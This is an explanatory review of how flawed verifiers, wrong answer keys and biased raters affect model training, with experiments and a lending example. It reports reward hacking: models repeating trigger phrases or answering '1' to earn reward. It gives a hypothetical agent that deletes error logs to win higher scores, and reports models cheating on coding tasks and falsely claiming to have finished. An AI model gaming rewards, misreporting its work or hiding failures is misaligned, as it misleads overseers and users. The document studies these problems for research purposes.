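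Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the others. They trained 51 more models, each with a different short phrase as the trigger. Four of these models show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
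|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that correlated with good answers led to plateaus. "Reason step by" and "Let me verify" both correlated with worse answers. "Reason step by" comes from the model's instructions, which the model learned to repeat instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer, and the model dropped it while learning to earn the reward by answering correctly.

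The verifier's error rate before training did not reliably predict these outcomes. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, allowing only those that were too high or only those that were too low. This reduced the initial number of false positives but made the final result worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the one-sided range taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. In another test, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so it learned as well as it would have with an accurate verifier.

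Youden's J doesn't predict the collapse either. The "python" verifier accepts every right answer, so its J can't be negative. The threshold at zero assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, but an ordinary answer earned the reward about 20% of the time at the start, while an answer containing "python" always earned it. When the trigger worked only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost normally.

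The same three outcomes appeared across repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The task is narrow and the triggers are artificial, but real verifiers have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judge was susceptible to stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to explain the decisions of rules written as code. In every replication run, training with a verifier that accepted too much led to a lower true reward than training on exact rewards.

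A developer who has only the flawed verifier may not notice the wrong answers it accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when reward rises while correctness falls, and shows that the information available during RLVR is generally not enough to detect those answers. The second lender has the same problem, because its files look exactly like an honest lender's.

### When the answer key is wrong

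Some earlier experiments suggested that wrong answer keys hardly matter, but in at least one of them, some of the supposedly wrong answers were right. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that a mathematics model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on right answers on MATH-500, a standard test. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of those wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checking program hadn't recognised the same answer in a different form.

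Zhu and Kang used stronger language models and manual checks to remove the right answers, which made up at least 16.4% of the dataset. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answer keys, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. Right answers mixed in with the wrong ones had therefore inflated the earlier result.

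These were active wrong labels, because they came from the same model's earlier mistakes. The model matched them easily, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys. It also explored less. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than it had before training, which suggests that training had made its existing mistakes more consistent. When half the labels were wrong, none of five modified training methods fixed this, including one that Zhu and Kang supplied with the true error rate.

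The damage can be much worse when the labels change along with the model. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) examines a method that has no answer key and treats the model's most common answer to each problem as correct. One small Qwen model gradually came to answer "1" to every problem. Its training reward rose as its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of problems whose correct answer was 1.

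Zhu and Kang also tested ordinary human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that 372 needed correcting. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This is the best evidence that wrong answer keys matter in practice, because nobody had planted the errors and some of the models were large. The experiment doesn't show whether thousands more examples with similar errors would have narrowed the gap.

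### False positives in a real test suite

Programming tests can also accept wrong answers, because a program may pass a few tests and still contain a bug. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training, and registered the main predictions and analysis in advance. Zhang trained two groups of models on the same 250 tasks from MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. One group trained on the original tests, and the other on a later collection with about 105 tests per task. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct.

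After 400 steps, training reward was 8.37 points higher under the original tests than under the larger collection. On new tasks, however, the models trained on the larger collection scored only 0.20 points higher. The 90% confidence interval for that difference, -0.42 to 0.74 points, was well inside the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set beforehand. The larger collection was also used for the final scoring, which should have favoured the models trained on it.

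Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives, the programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger collection, and judged about 48% to be actually wrong. Most of the others failed because the newer tests were faulty or relied on conventions that the task hadn't specified. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was a false positive, so every positive advantage went to a program that would have failed the larger collection.

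Even so, the share of false positives among rewarded programs didn't grow over 400 training steps. Two other small models showed no growth over 800 steps, although the test on one of them could have missed a moderate rise. The models already made the same mistakes before training. Zhang could also predict which tasks would produce false positives by sampling 16 programs per task before training. On the tasks this check flagged, about 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the others.

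### Do these results conflict?

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of flawed verifiers and concluded that most of the apparent contradictions between them come from comparing different kinds of error. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning, and false positives that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the model can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect.

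The kind of error each study used explains much of the disagreement between "good enough" and "destructive". Plesner and colleagues inverted results at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model already tended to give. The two results are also closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Zhu and Kang's model lost only about 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong.

The line between errors that a model can and can't exploit is less clear. Gupta and Joshi put both Zhu and Kang's wrong keys and Zhang's weak tests among the errors that a model can't exploit, but the models in both experiments received a lot of reward from them. A better explanation may be whether one habit earns reward on many problems. Writing "python" earned the reward on every sum, and answering "1" earned it on every problem once "1" had become the majority answer. A bug that passes the tests for one programming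 task usually earns nothing on the next, and each wrong key applies to a single problem. None of these experiments varied that property on its own, so this is still a hypothesis.

The training set-up accounts for other differences. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by up to 30.7 points. Their set-up penalized moving away from the original model and left out clipping, a common limit on how far each update can move the model. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points. The choice of model also matters. Lv and colleagues' Llama model collapsed with only 30% of rewards flipped, although the J of 0.4 at that rate predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

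Researchers still disagree about why random rewards improve some models. They raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, but had little effect on Llama models or made them worse. One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers attribute the gains to clipping or to the model's existing ability. The dispute affects much of this research because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

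## Can a capable pretrained model see past its teachers' mistakes?

A model that learns only from distorted labels has nothing to check them against. Large language models spend most of their training predicting text from books and the internet, before anyone labels their answers. This stage, called pretraining, might allow a model to treat a biased label as a mistake. Suppose the second lender used a model that had already learned from other lenders' records. A 32% repayment rate for group B might fit those records badly. The proof of the error floor doesn't rule this out, since it covers only methods that use the distorted labels alone.

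### Predictable errors and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the pessimistic case in a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. The forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes his claim that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that predicts their ratings perfectly has to predict the errors too. A powerful system that maximises those ratings will then favour whatever people overrate.

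One participant in the dialogue gives the example of a day at a theme park where queues took up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memory. If most people remember queues this way, a million more theme park ratings will only make it look more certain that queues hardly matter.

The other participant asks why a small, predictable error should be fatal and not just harmful. An approximate reward model is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but human ratings are sometimes very far from what people want, and a system that optimises hard for high ratings will find those cases. The damage from an error therefore depends on how hard the system optimises, as well as on whether the error is permanent.

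The first participant expects a model to form a fairly human concept of happiness without any labels, but also expects training on ratings to make the model track the rating process instead. Similarly, training on labeled photographs could produce a model that identifies apples or one that predicts what raters say. Given a photograph of a note offering $100 to anyone who labels it "apple", the first model will reject the label, while the second may accept it. The two models agree on ordinary photographs of fruit, so even a trillion of those wouldn't show which one the training had produced, and a trillion examples of happy situations might leave the same uncertainty about "happy".

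Rolnick and colleagues found that deep networks tolerate a large number of wrong labels, and people who doubt Yudkowsky's conclusion have cited this finding. But the experiments didn't cover the case that worries Yudkowsky, in which most raters make the same mistake.

A better reply is that pretraining could make the intended behaviour simpler to learn, as Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and for a model that already represents the difference between true and false statements, "give the true answer" may be simpler than "give the true answer unless a hurried rater would prefer another one". A third reply is that researchers can model predictable errors and subtract them. Researchers have tested both ideas.

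### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked for a way to study people supervising models more capable than themselves. They replaced the people with a small model. First they trained the small model on true labels and had it label new examples, with all its mistakes. Then they trained a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on true labels, to see how well it could do. If the student beats its teacher, that is weak-to-strong generalization. They measured it by the performance gap recovered:

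gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model trained on true labels − teacher).

In one test, AlexNet, an old image classifier, was 56.6% accurate. A stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels. With AlexNet's labels, it gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, or 41.5% of the gap. Recovering a higher percentage doesn't always mean a model is better. A smaller model trained on AlexNet's labels recovered 57.8% of its gap because it had less to gain, but it was only 60.7% accurate.

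The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, and sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size | Passing the labels through models of increasing size |
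| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the answers, ignoring the preferences |

The reward for confidence, which reinforces the student's own prediction even where the teacher's label disagrees, had the largest effect. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little or did harm on some tasks, especially when teacher and student were similar in size. EleutherAI, a research group, later tried several ways to improve weak-to-strong generalization, and only a version of the confidence reward showed possible signs of helping consistently.

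These results are three years old but still good evidence that a pretrained model can correct some of its teacher's mistakes. The preference task is the closest to RLHF, and it had the worst results. Its "true" labels were also human preferences, so a student that recovered 100% of the gap would have learned whatever biases those people had. This task therefore couldn't show that a model can correct human raters' mistakes.

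### When the student imitates instead

Burns and colleagues point out that a student fitted to its teacher's labels should, with infinite data, copy the teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. The students did well partly because they had limited data and trained on it only briefly.

When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy on the preference task often rose at first and then fell before the student had finished its first pass through the data. Every example in a first pass is new, so additional weak labels caused the fall, not repetition. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by around 5 percentage points on preferences and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires true labels.

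A student is also more likely to copy errors that it can easily predict. Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions, using classifiers that read a language model's internal features. When the teacher used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes and barely improved on the teacher. When they instead flipped labels at random to produce the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

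They then made imitation trivial by stating the teacher's answer in every question. Ordinary training recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with around 20% on the original questions. Training with the reward for confidence recovered 4.6%, compared with around 80%.

In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. This encouraging result may not carry over to human teachers, because pretraining data contains far more about how people go wrong than about how a particular small model does. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be much easier for future models to imitate, and that their own results may therefore be too optimistic.

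Later theoretical work describes when the student outperforms its teacher. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study simple networks that get stronger as they get wider. In the best case they find, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. The improvement shrinks or disappears with other stopping times or harder targets. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse small image networks and find that, when data is abundant, the student corrects labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against excessive training, and proves limits on the student's error that depend on how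 accurate the teacher is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

### Teachers with systematic errors

Weak teachers' mistakes are not purely random, and some are more systematic than others. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), earlier theory found that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct the errors. For example, suppose a teacher mislabels a few photographs of camels. If the student's features place those photographs among many correctly labelled camels, the correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones. But if the teacher mislabels every camel standing on grass, and the student's features group those camels together, the nearby labels are also wrong and can't correct the mistake.

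*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses this kind of problem. For example, cows are usually photographed in pastures and camels in deserts, so a teacher may confuse the animal with its background. Photographs with unusual backgrounds form the minority group. Liu and colleagues compare this group's share of the data used to train the teacher with its share of the data the teacher labels for the student.

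If the shares are equal, the student always beats the teacher once it has enough of the teacher's labels. If they differ, the student may fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference between the shares grows. The paper's experiments on real images support the theory.

This is a fairly mild kind of distortion. In their model, the teacher's original labels contain only random errors, and both teacher and student could represent the right answer perfectly. The student can still fail because the teacher learned from a different mixture of cases. World two is harder because the teacher's own training labels would be wrong.

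Liu and colleagues propose training the student a second time, using only the cases where it was most confident after the first round and a training objective less sensitive to wrong labels. This method doesn't require knowing which photographs belong to the minority, and it consistently improved results across ten teacher-student pairs. But it depends on confidence being a reasonable guide to correctness, and *Trust Functions* cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can ruin a student's training when the type of case changes.

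### Telling the model what is wrong with the feedback

If raters make predictable mistakes, a developer could describe the mistakes to the model. Harris and colleagues do this in evaluation-conditioned training, published in August 2026. During training, each example comes with a description of the evaluator whose judgement it reflects, such as "strongly progressive". In use, the model is given a description of a better evaluator that never appeared in the training data. The hope is that the model has learned how answers depend on the evaluator and can extend the pattern to this new one.

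They first tried it on political writing. They created 3,240 pairs of prompts and had a language model answer them from one of four political positions, two progressive and two conservative. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on these slanted answers with correct descriptions, shuffled descriptions or none. On 1,350 new pairs, each asking for both sides of an issue, they told the model trained with descriptions that its evaluator was unbiased.

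| Training | Even-handed answers |
|---|---|
| Slanted answers, no description | 49.8% |
| Slanted answers, shuffled descriptions | 49.4% |
| Slanted answers, correct descriptions | 64.8% |
| No training on slanted answers | 82.0% |

The correct descriptions helped, and the comparison with shuffled ones shows that the extra text alone wasn't responsible. But the method undid less than half of the damage from the slanted answers, so leaving those answers out would have been better. The language model that did the scoring came from the same family as the one that wrote the training answers, which may have affected the results.

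The second experiment was about sycophancy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so, or a reward equal to the evaluator's "suggestibility" for agreeing. The model was told the suggestibility, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 during training and was described as zero in the test.

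The model wrongly agreed with the user 47.9% of the time without descriptions and 21.6% of the time with them, and its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These figures are averages over nine training runs. The model learned to use the description in six of them and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

The experiment is easier than it sounds because a good part of the feedback was already honest, and the description showed which part. Whenever suggestibility was below 1, telling the truth earned more than agreeing. If the suggestibility values were spread evenly, a model without descriptions would have earned the same on average for agreeing with a wrong answer as for correcting it.

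The political experiment had a similar advantage, because its slanted answers leaned in opposite directions and "unbiased" lay somewhere between them. Raters who all share one bias don't provide that variation. The second lender's staff all misrecord group B in the same way, so a description of them would be the same on every record. The method also needs someone to write accurate descriptions, and anyone who can do that already knows a lot about the distortion.

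### Using the model to improve its own training data

Since a student can be more accurate than its labels, its answers could replace some of them. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, tested this on example answers, which are the labels in the first stage of training a chatbot. They call the method iterative label refinement. Each round has five steps:

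1. Split the example answers into two halves.
2. Train one copy of the model on each half.
3. Have each copy write new answers to the questions in the half it didn't train on, so that it can't simply repeat memorised mistakes.
4. Ask the unreliable supervisor to compare each new answer with the old one.
5. Replace the old answer where the supervisor prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset per round, and retrain the original model from scratch.

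They compared this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of RLHF that adjusts the model directly towards the preferred answers. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following. Small models supplied the flawed example answers and the flawed comparisons for larger models.

DPO brought little or no improvement, and sometimes made the model worse. With unreliable comparisons, it needed a heavy penalty on changing the model to keep the model from learning to exploit them. But the penalty also prevented the large changes needed to remove mistakes the model had learned from the examples. Label refinement avoids this trade-off by changing the data and starting the training again, and it did better than DPO in all four combinations of task and model. The gains were modest. On mathematics, with a 2-billion-parameter supervisor and a 7-billion-parameter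 student, all scores over six rounds were between 35% and 38.5%.

Ye and colleagues also recruited people to answer 1,000 instructions, taking one to two minutes on each, and to compare answers in 30 to 60 seconds. One person explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest that isn't on any map, and another worker accepted the model's correct explanation instead. After two rounds, label refinement again outperformed DPO.

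The method works as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time, a condition much like that for a majority vote. Ye and colleagues argue that errors in this kind of task tend to be systematic. But they trained the small models that made the comparisons to prefer correct answers, so those models' errors came from a lack of ability rather than a taught bias. If most supervisors prefer a fluent wrong answer, each round will replace good labels with bad ones. Removing the supervisor doesn't help either, since performance got worse when Ye and colleagues accepted new answers without any comparison.

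### When raters see only part of what happened

Even honest, consistent and fully rational raters can reward deception if they can't see everything the model did. Suppose an AI agent runs a computing job that is worth 10 if it works and 0 if it fails, and the rater sees only the log. If the log shows errors, the job failed, so the rater scores it 0. The rater believes that a job with a clean log has a 90% chance of having worked, so scores it 9.

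The agent could work carefully, succeed 70% of the time and leave any errors in the log. Or it could work carelessly, succeed 50% of the time and delete the errors.

| Behaviour | True value | Average score from the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work, honest log | 7 | 6.3 |
| Careless work, errors deleted | 5 | 9 |

Training on the scores favours the second behaviour. With more ratings, the reward model learns more precisely that a clean log scores 9, which strengthens this preference.

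A general result explains this. A policy's overestimation is the average amount by which raters overrate it, and its underestimation is the average amount by which they underrate it. Its score minus its true value therefore equals its overestimation minus its underestimation. If neither the policy with the highest true value nor the policy with the highest score is best on both measures, the second has a higher score and a lower true value than the first, so its score minus its true value is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

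In the example, overestimation rises from 0 to 4.5. This is deception in effect, whether or not the agent intends it. Reducing underestimation is harmless in itself, but the agent may waste effort on it, like a child who vacuums only the rooms their parents are in.

By the same mathematics, subtracting the errors can sometimes work. Suppose the developer knows that raters believe a clean log means success 90% of the time. If raters score a clean log 9 and any failure 0, whether hidden or visible, then success is worth 9/0.9 = 10. If the training process can also check whether each job really worked, it can reward the outcome instead of the log. But if a hidden failure might be worse than a visible one, the score for a clean log depends on two unknowns, the value of success and the value of a hidden failure, and more scores for clean logs can't separate them.

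So the third reply to Yudkowsky is sometimes right. Developers can correct for a predictable error if they know what raters see and believe, and if no two sets of values would produce the same ratings. The second condition often doesn't hold. The example also assumes the rater's beliefs stay fixed. A rater who discovered the deleted errors would trust clean logs less, although the agent might then find something else to hide.

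### Is there a limit on how much feedback can convey?

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, argues for a limit that has nothing to do with hidden information. People can put only so much of what they want into a judgement, so Cao treats feedback as a communication channel with a limited capacity. Suppose people might want any of M different things, all equally likely, and the feedback carries at most C units of information about which. The average loss is then at least

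(loss from acting on the wrong target) × (1 − (C + log 2) / log M).

With 16 possible targets and one bit of feedback, the second factor is 1 − (1 + 1)/4, or one half. If acting on the wrong target always gives a loss of 1, the average loss is at least 0.5. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that labels alone can't bring the loss below this limit.

That conclusion assumes that each label describes a new target, because the learner in Cao's model gets only one piece of feedback about a target before facing the next. But labellers usually give many labels about the same target. Four accurate yes-or-no answers, for example, are enough to pick out one of 16 fixed targets. Cao's upper limit on error allows the total information to grow in proportion to the number of labels, so the formula gives no reason why more data should stop helping when the target is fixed.

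Capacity also differs from accuracy. A rater who always gives the opposite of the right answer conveys as much information as a perfect one, because anyone who knows this can reverse the answers. A rater can also convey a lot about most questions but nothing about the one that matters. More labels can't help with that question, for the same reason that there is an error floor, and not because the rater lacks capacity.

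### Errors that reviewers don't catch

A more practical worry is that nobody will notice when a model has inherited its teachers' mistakes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute, considers plans to have AI agents research how to make later AI systems safe. It argues that this research includes many tasks with no clear standard of success, where human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about how a model will behave in use.

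Agents trained on human judgements of such work will learn to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can always rely on this kind of correction, because people may release a dangerous system based on a mistaken assessment before anyone finds the error.

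More research of the same kind might not help. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in ten million, but if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions, and so are the people who review them.

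The argument is plausible, but direct evidence for it is limited. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models make serious errors on hard tasks, but testers caught those errors, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The figures don't include errors that everybody misses, which are hard to count.

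The two remedies Bowkis and colleagues discuss are also unproven. One is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over, as weak-to-strong generalization would suggest. But if nobody can judge the harder task, nobody can confirm that the skill carried over. The other is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, although some parts may still need judgement and their errors may be related. To measure how well either remedy works, they suggest tests where people already know the right answer, such as having non-experts supervise tasks that experts can mark, or giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends.

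## Can distorted labels be corrected without knowing the truth?

A developer who can't get better labels may still be able to correct for the errors in the existing ones. If the developer knows how often each kind of error occurs, this takes only arithmetic. Estimating those rates without any true labels is hard, and every method for doing so substitutes an assumption for the true labels.

### Undoing the lenders' errors

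Let a be the probability that the records show a repayer as a defaulter, and b the probability that they show a defaulter as a repayer. Then

true repayment rate = (recorded repayment rate − b) / (1 − a − b).

*Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (Gish, Silovsky and colleagues, 2019) derives this formula for errors that don't depend on the features. In world one, a and b are both 20%, so the formula correctly converts group B's recorded rate of 68% to (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 80%, and group A's 74% to 90%.

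The formula also works in world two if the lender applies it to each group separately. With a at 60% and b at zero, it turns group B's recorded 32% back into 80%. The lender could instead leave the recorded rates alone and move the cut-off for predicting repayment from 50% to (1 − a + b)/2, which is 20% for group B.

But suppose the lender knows only the overall error rate. Out of 1,000 applicants, 890 repay and staff misrecord 48 of them, or about 5.4%. Correcting both groups with that figure raises group B's estimated repayment rate from 32% to only about 34%, so the model still rejects the group. It also raises group A's rate from 90%, which was already correct, to 95%. More records would make the 5.4% more precise, but it would still be an average of the two groups' error rates, 0% and 60%.

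The lender can't work out the 60% from its files. If staff never invent repayments, a recorded repayment rate of 32% fits any misrecording rate from 0%, where 32% of the group really repay, to 68%, where everyone does. The best prediction is repayment if staff misrecord more than 36% of repayers, and default if they misrecord fewer. The lender therefore has to get the misrecording rate from somewhere else, which is the same problem that produces the error floor.

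Gish and colleagues show that correction also multiplies any sampling error in the estimated recorded rate by 1/(1 − a − b), which is about 1.7 in world one and 2.5 for group B in world two. More data can offset this, but not a mistake in a or b. If the lender believes that staff misrecord 50% of group B's repayers when they actually misrecord 60%, its estimate will settle at 64%, however many records it has.

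### Building the correction into training

The lender has only two averages to correct, but a neural network may never see two cases with the same features. In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues proposed instead correcting the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimise. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) sets out their formula, which replaces the penalty for each recorded label with a combination of the penalties for both possible labels.

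In world one, the corrected penalty is 4/3 for contradicting a record and −1/3 for agreeing with it. For a borrower who really repaid, the record is right 80% of the time. The average penalty is 0.8 × (−1/3) + 0.2 × 4/3 = 0 for predicting repayment and 0.8 × 4/3 + 0.2 × (−1/3) = 1 for predicting default. These are the same penalties that perfect records would give.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this to any number of classes by multiplying the penalties by the inverse of the transition matrix. They call this backward correction because it works back from the recorded labels to the true ones. Their alternative, forward correction, applies the matrix's error rates to the model's predictions. If the model predicts an 80% chance of repayment in world one, forward correction turns this into 68%, the rate that the faulty records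 would show, and compares that with the records. The model then fits the records best when it predicts the true probability. With the right matrix, unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both corrections lead to the classifier that true labels would have produced.

Patrini and colleagues tested the corrections on images with planted label errors that depended only on the class. Their hardest test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They changed 60% of each class's labels to one particular similar class, so the wrong label was more common than the right one. A network was 68.5% accurate when trained on clean labels, 17.1% when trained on the distorted labels without correction, and 68.4% when trained on the distorted labels with forward correction using the true matrix.

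So correction can overcome even a misleading majority if somebody supplies the error rates. When Patrini and colleagues instead estimated them from the distorted labels, accuracy was 15.9%, slightly worse than with no correction.

### Estimating the matrix from anchor points

Their estimate relies on anchor points, the cases whose true class is certain. Nobody has marked these cases, so the method selects likely candidates. It first trains an ordinary network on the noisy labels. For each class, it then finds the image with the highest predicted probability of carrying that label, and assumes that the image belongs to the class. If the image chosen for "truck" has an 80% predicted probability of being labeled "truck" and a 20% probability of being labeled "automobile", the method estimates that 20% of trucks are labeled "automobile".

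On CIFAR-100, this step probably picked the wrong images. Suppose 60% of otters carry the label "seal", while only 40% of seals do. The images most likely to carry that label are then otters, so the method uses an otter as its certain example of a seal. Patrini and colleagues instead suggest that the estimator did poorly on this dataset because each class has few images. The estimate was better on CIFAR-10, where fewer classes had planted errors. With 60% of the labels in those classes wrong, a 14-layer network was 57.6% accurate without correction, 74.8% with the estimated matrix and 84.5% with the true one.

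Neither lender has any anchor points, because some borrowers in both groups default. If the second lender used the method anyway, it would treat group A, which has the higher recorded repayment rate, as certain to repay and group B as certain to default. The "corrected" repayment rates would be 100% for group A and 0% for group B. The first lender would get the same result, so the correction would make its accurate model wrong.

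Real anchor points wouldn't help the second lender either. Suppose it also lends to people who always repay because their savings fully cover their loans, and staff record all of them correctly. The lender would conclude that staff never misrecord repayers, so it would leave group B's records unchanged. The method assumes both that some cases have a true label that is certain and that those cases are mislabeled as often as the rest of their class.

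Patrini and colleagues also tried forward correction on a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors. They calculated the matrix from 50,000 photographs that had both a noisy label and a checked one, but the correction only raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the checked labels alone gave 75.2%. A likely reason for the small gain is that the errors depended on the photograph as well as the type of clothing.

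### Removing suspect labels

Another approach is to look for individual wrong labels and delete them. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular method called confident learning. It trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict the rest of the labels, and marks a label as suspect if the model gives it a low probability. It also estimates how often each true label goes with each recorded one. Both steps use the model's predictions in place of the true labels.

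This works fairly well in world one. Out of 1,000 records, a model that has learned the recorded rates would mark all 266 recorded defaults as suspect. Of these, 178 are wrong, which is most of the 200 wrong labels, but the lender would also lose 88 correct ones.

In world two, the model learns that 10% of group A default and 32% of group B repay. With any cut-off between 32% and 68%, the method marks 122 labels as suspect, those of the 90 defaulters in group A and the 32 recorded repayers in group B. All 122 are correct, and the method misses all 48 wrong labels. If the lender deletes the suspect labels, the remaining records will show that everybody in group A repays and everybody in group B defaults.

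The method finds errors by looking for labels to which the model assigns a low probability. If the errors follow a pattern that the model has learned, the model assigns low probabilities to the correct labels instead, and the method deletes those. Extra data with the same pattern lowers these probabilities further.

Goswami and colleagues note that confident learning assumes class-dependent noise. They also describe a method that compares each label with those of the most similar cases, without using a trained classifier. This method assumes that similar cases have the same true label. It can catch an isolated error, but not one that the similar cases share.

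### Modelling each rater

When several people label each case, their disagreements provide information about their errors. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed estimating a separate transition matrix for each rater. A common way to do this is to treat the majority label as the truth at first and calculate each rater's error rates against it. The method then re-estimates the most likely true labels, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and uses those labels to recalculate the error rates, repeating until the results stop changing. With two equally common classes, one rater who is right 90% of the time can outvote five who are each right 60% of the time.

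Such a model can succeed where a majority vote fails. Suppose three clerks separately record every loan in group B, and each independently misrecords 60% of the repayers. A majority of the clerks will record repayment for 28% of the loans. But each clerk records 32% of the loans as repaid, and any two clerks agree on "repaid" for 12.8%, so when one clerk records a repayment, a second does too 40% of the time. If clerks never record a repayment that didn't happen, each must be catching 40% of the repayers, and the true repayment rate is 0.32/0.4, or 80%.

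This calculation depends on the clerks making their mistakes independently. If all three misrecord the same 60% of repayers, perhaps on a manager's instructions, they will agree about every loan, and the model will estimate their error rate as zero. An honest fourth clerk would disagree with them on 48 of every 1,000 loans across both groups, and the model would count those disagreements as the honest clerk's errors.

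Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a related model from educational testing, called a many-facet Rasch model, to adjust their 15 raters' scores for summaries. The data contained 6,312 ratings covering 639 news articles, with scores from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The model treats the log-odds of a summary getting a particular score, as opposed to the one below, as

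quality of the summary − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − the rater's threshold for that score.

The thresholds allow for raters who avoid the ends of the scale. The model can separate quality from severity only if the raters' work overlaps, for example when two people score the same summary or summaries of the same article. Agreement was modest, ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

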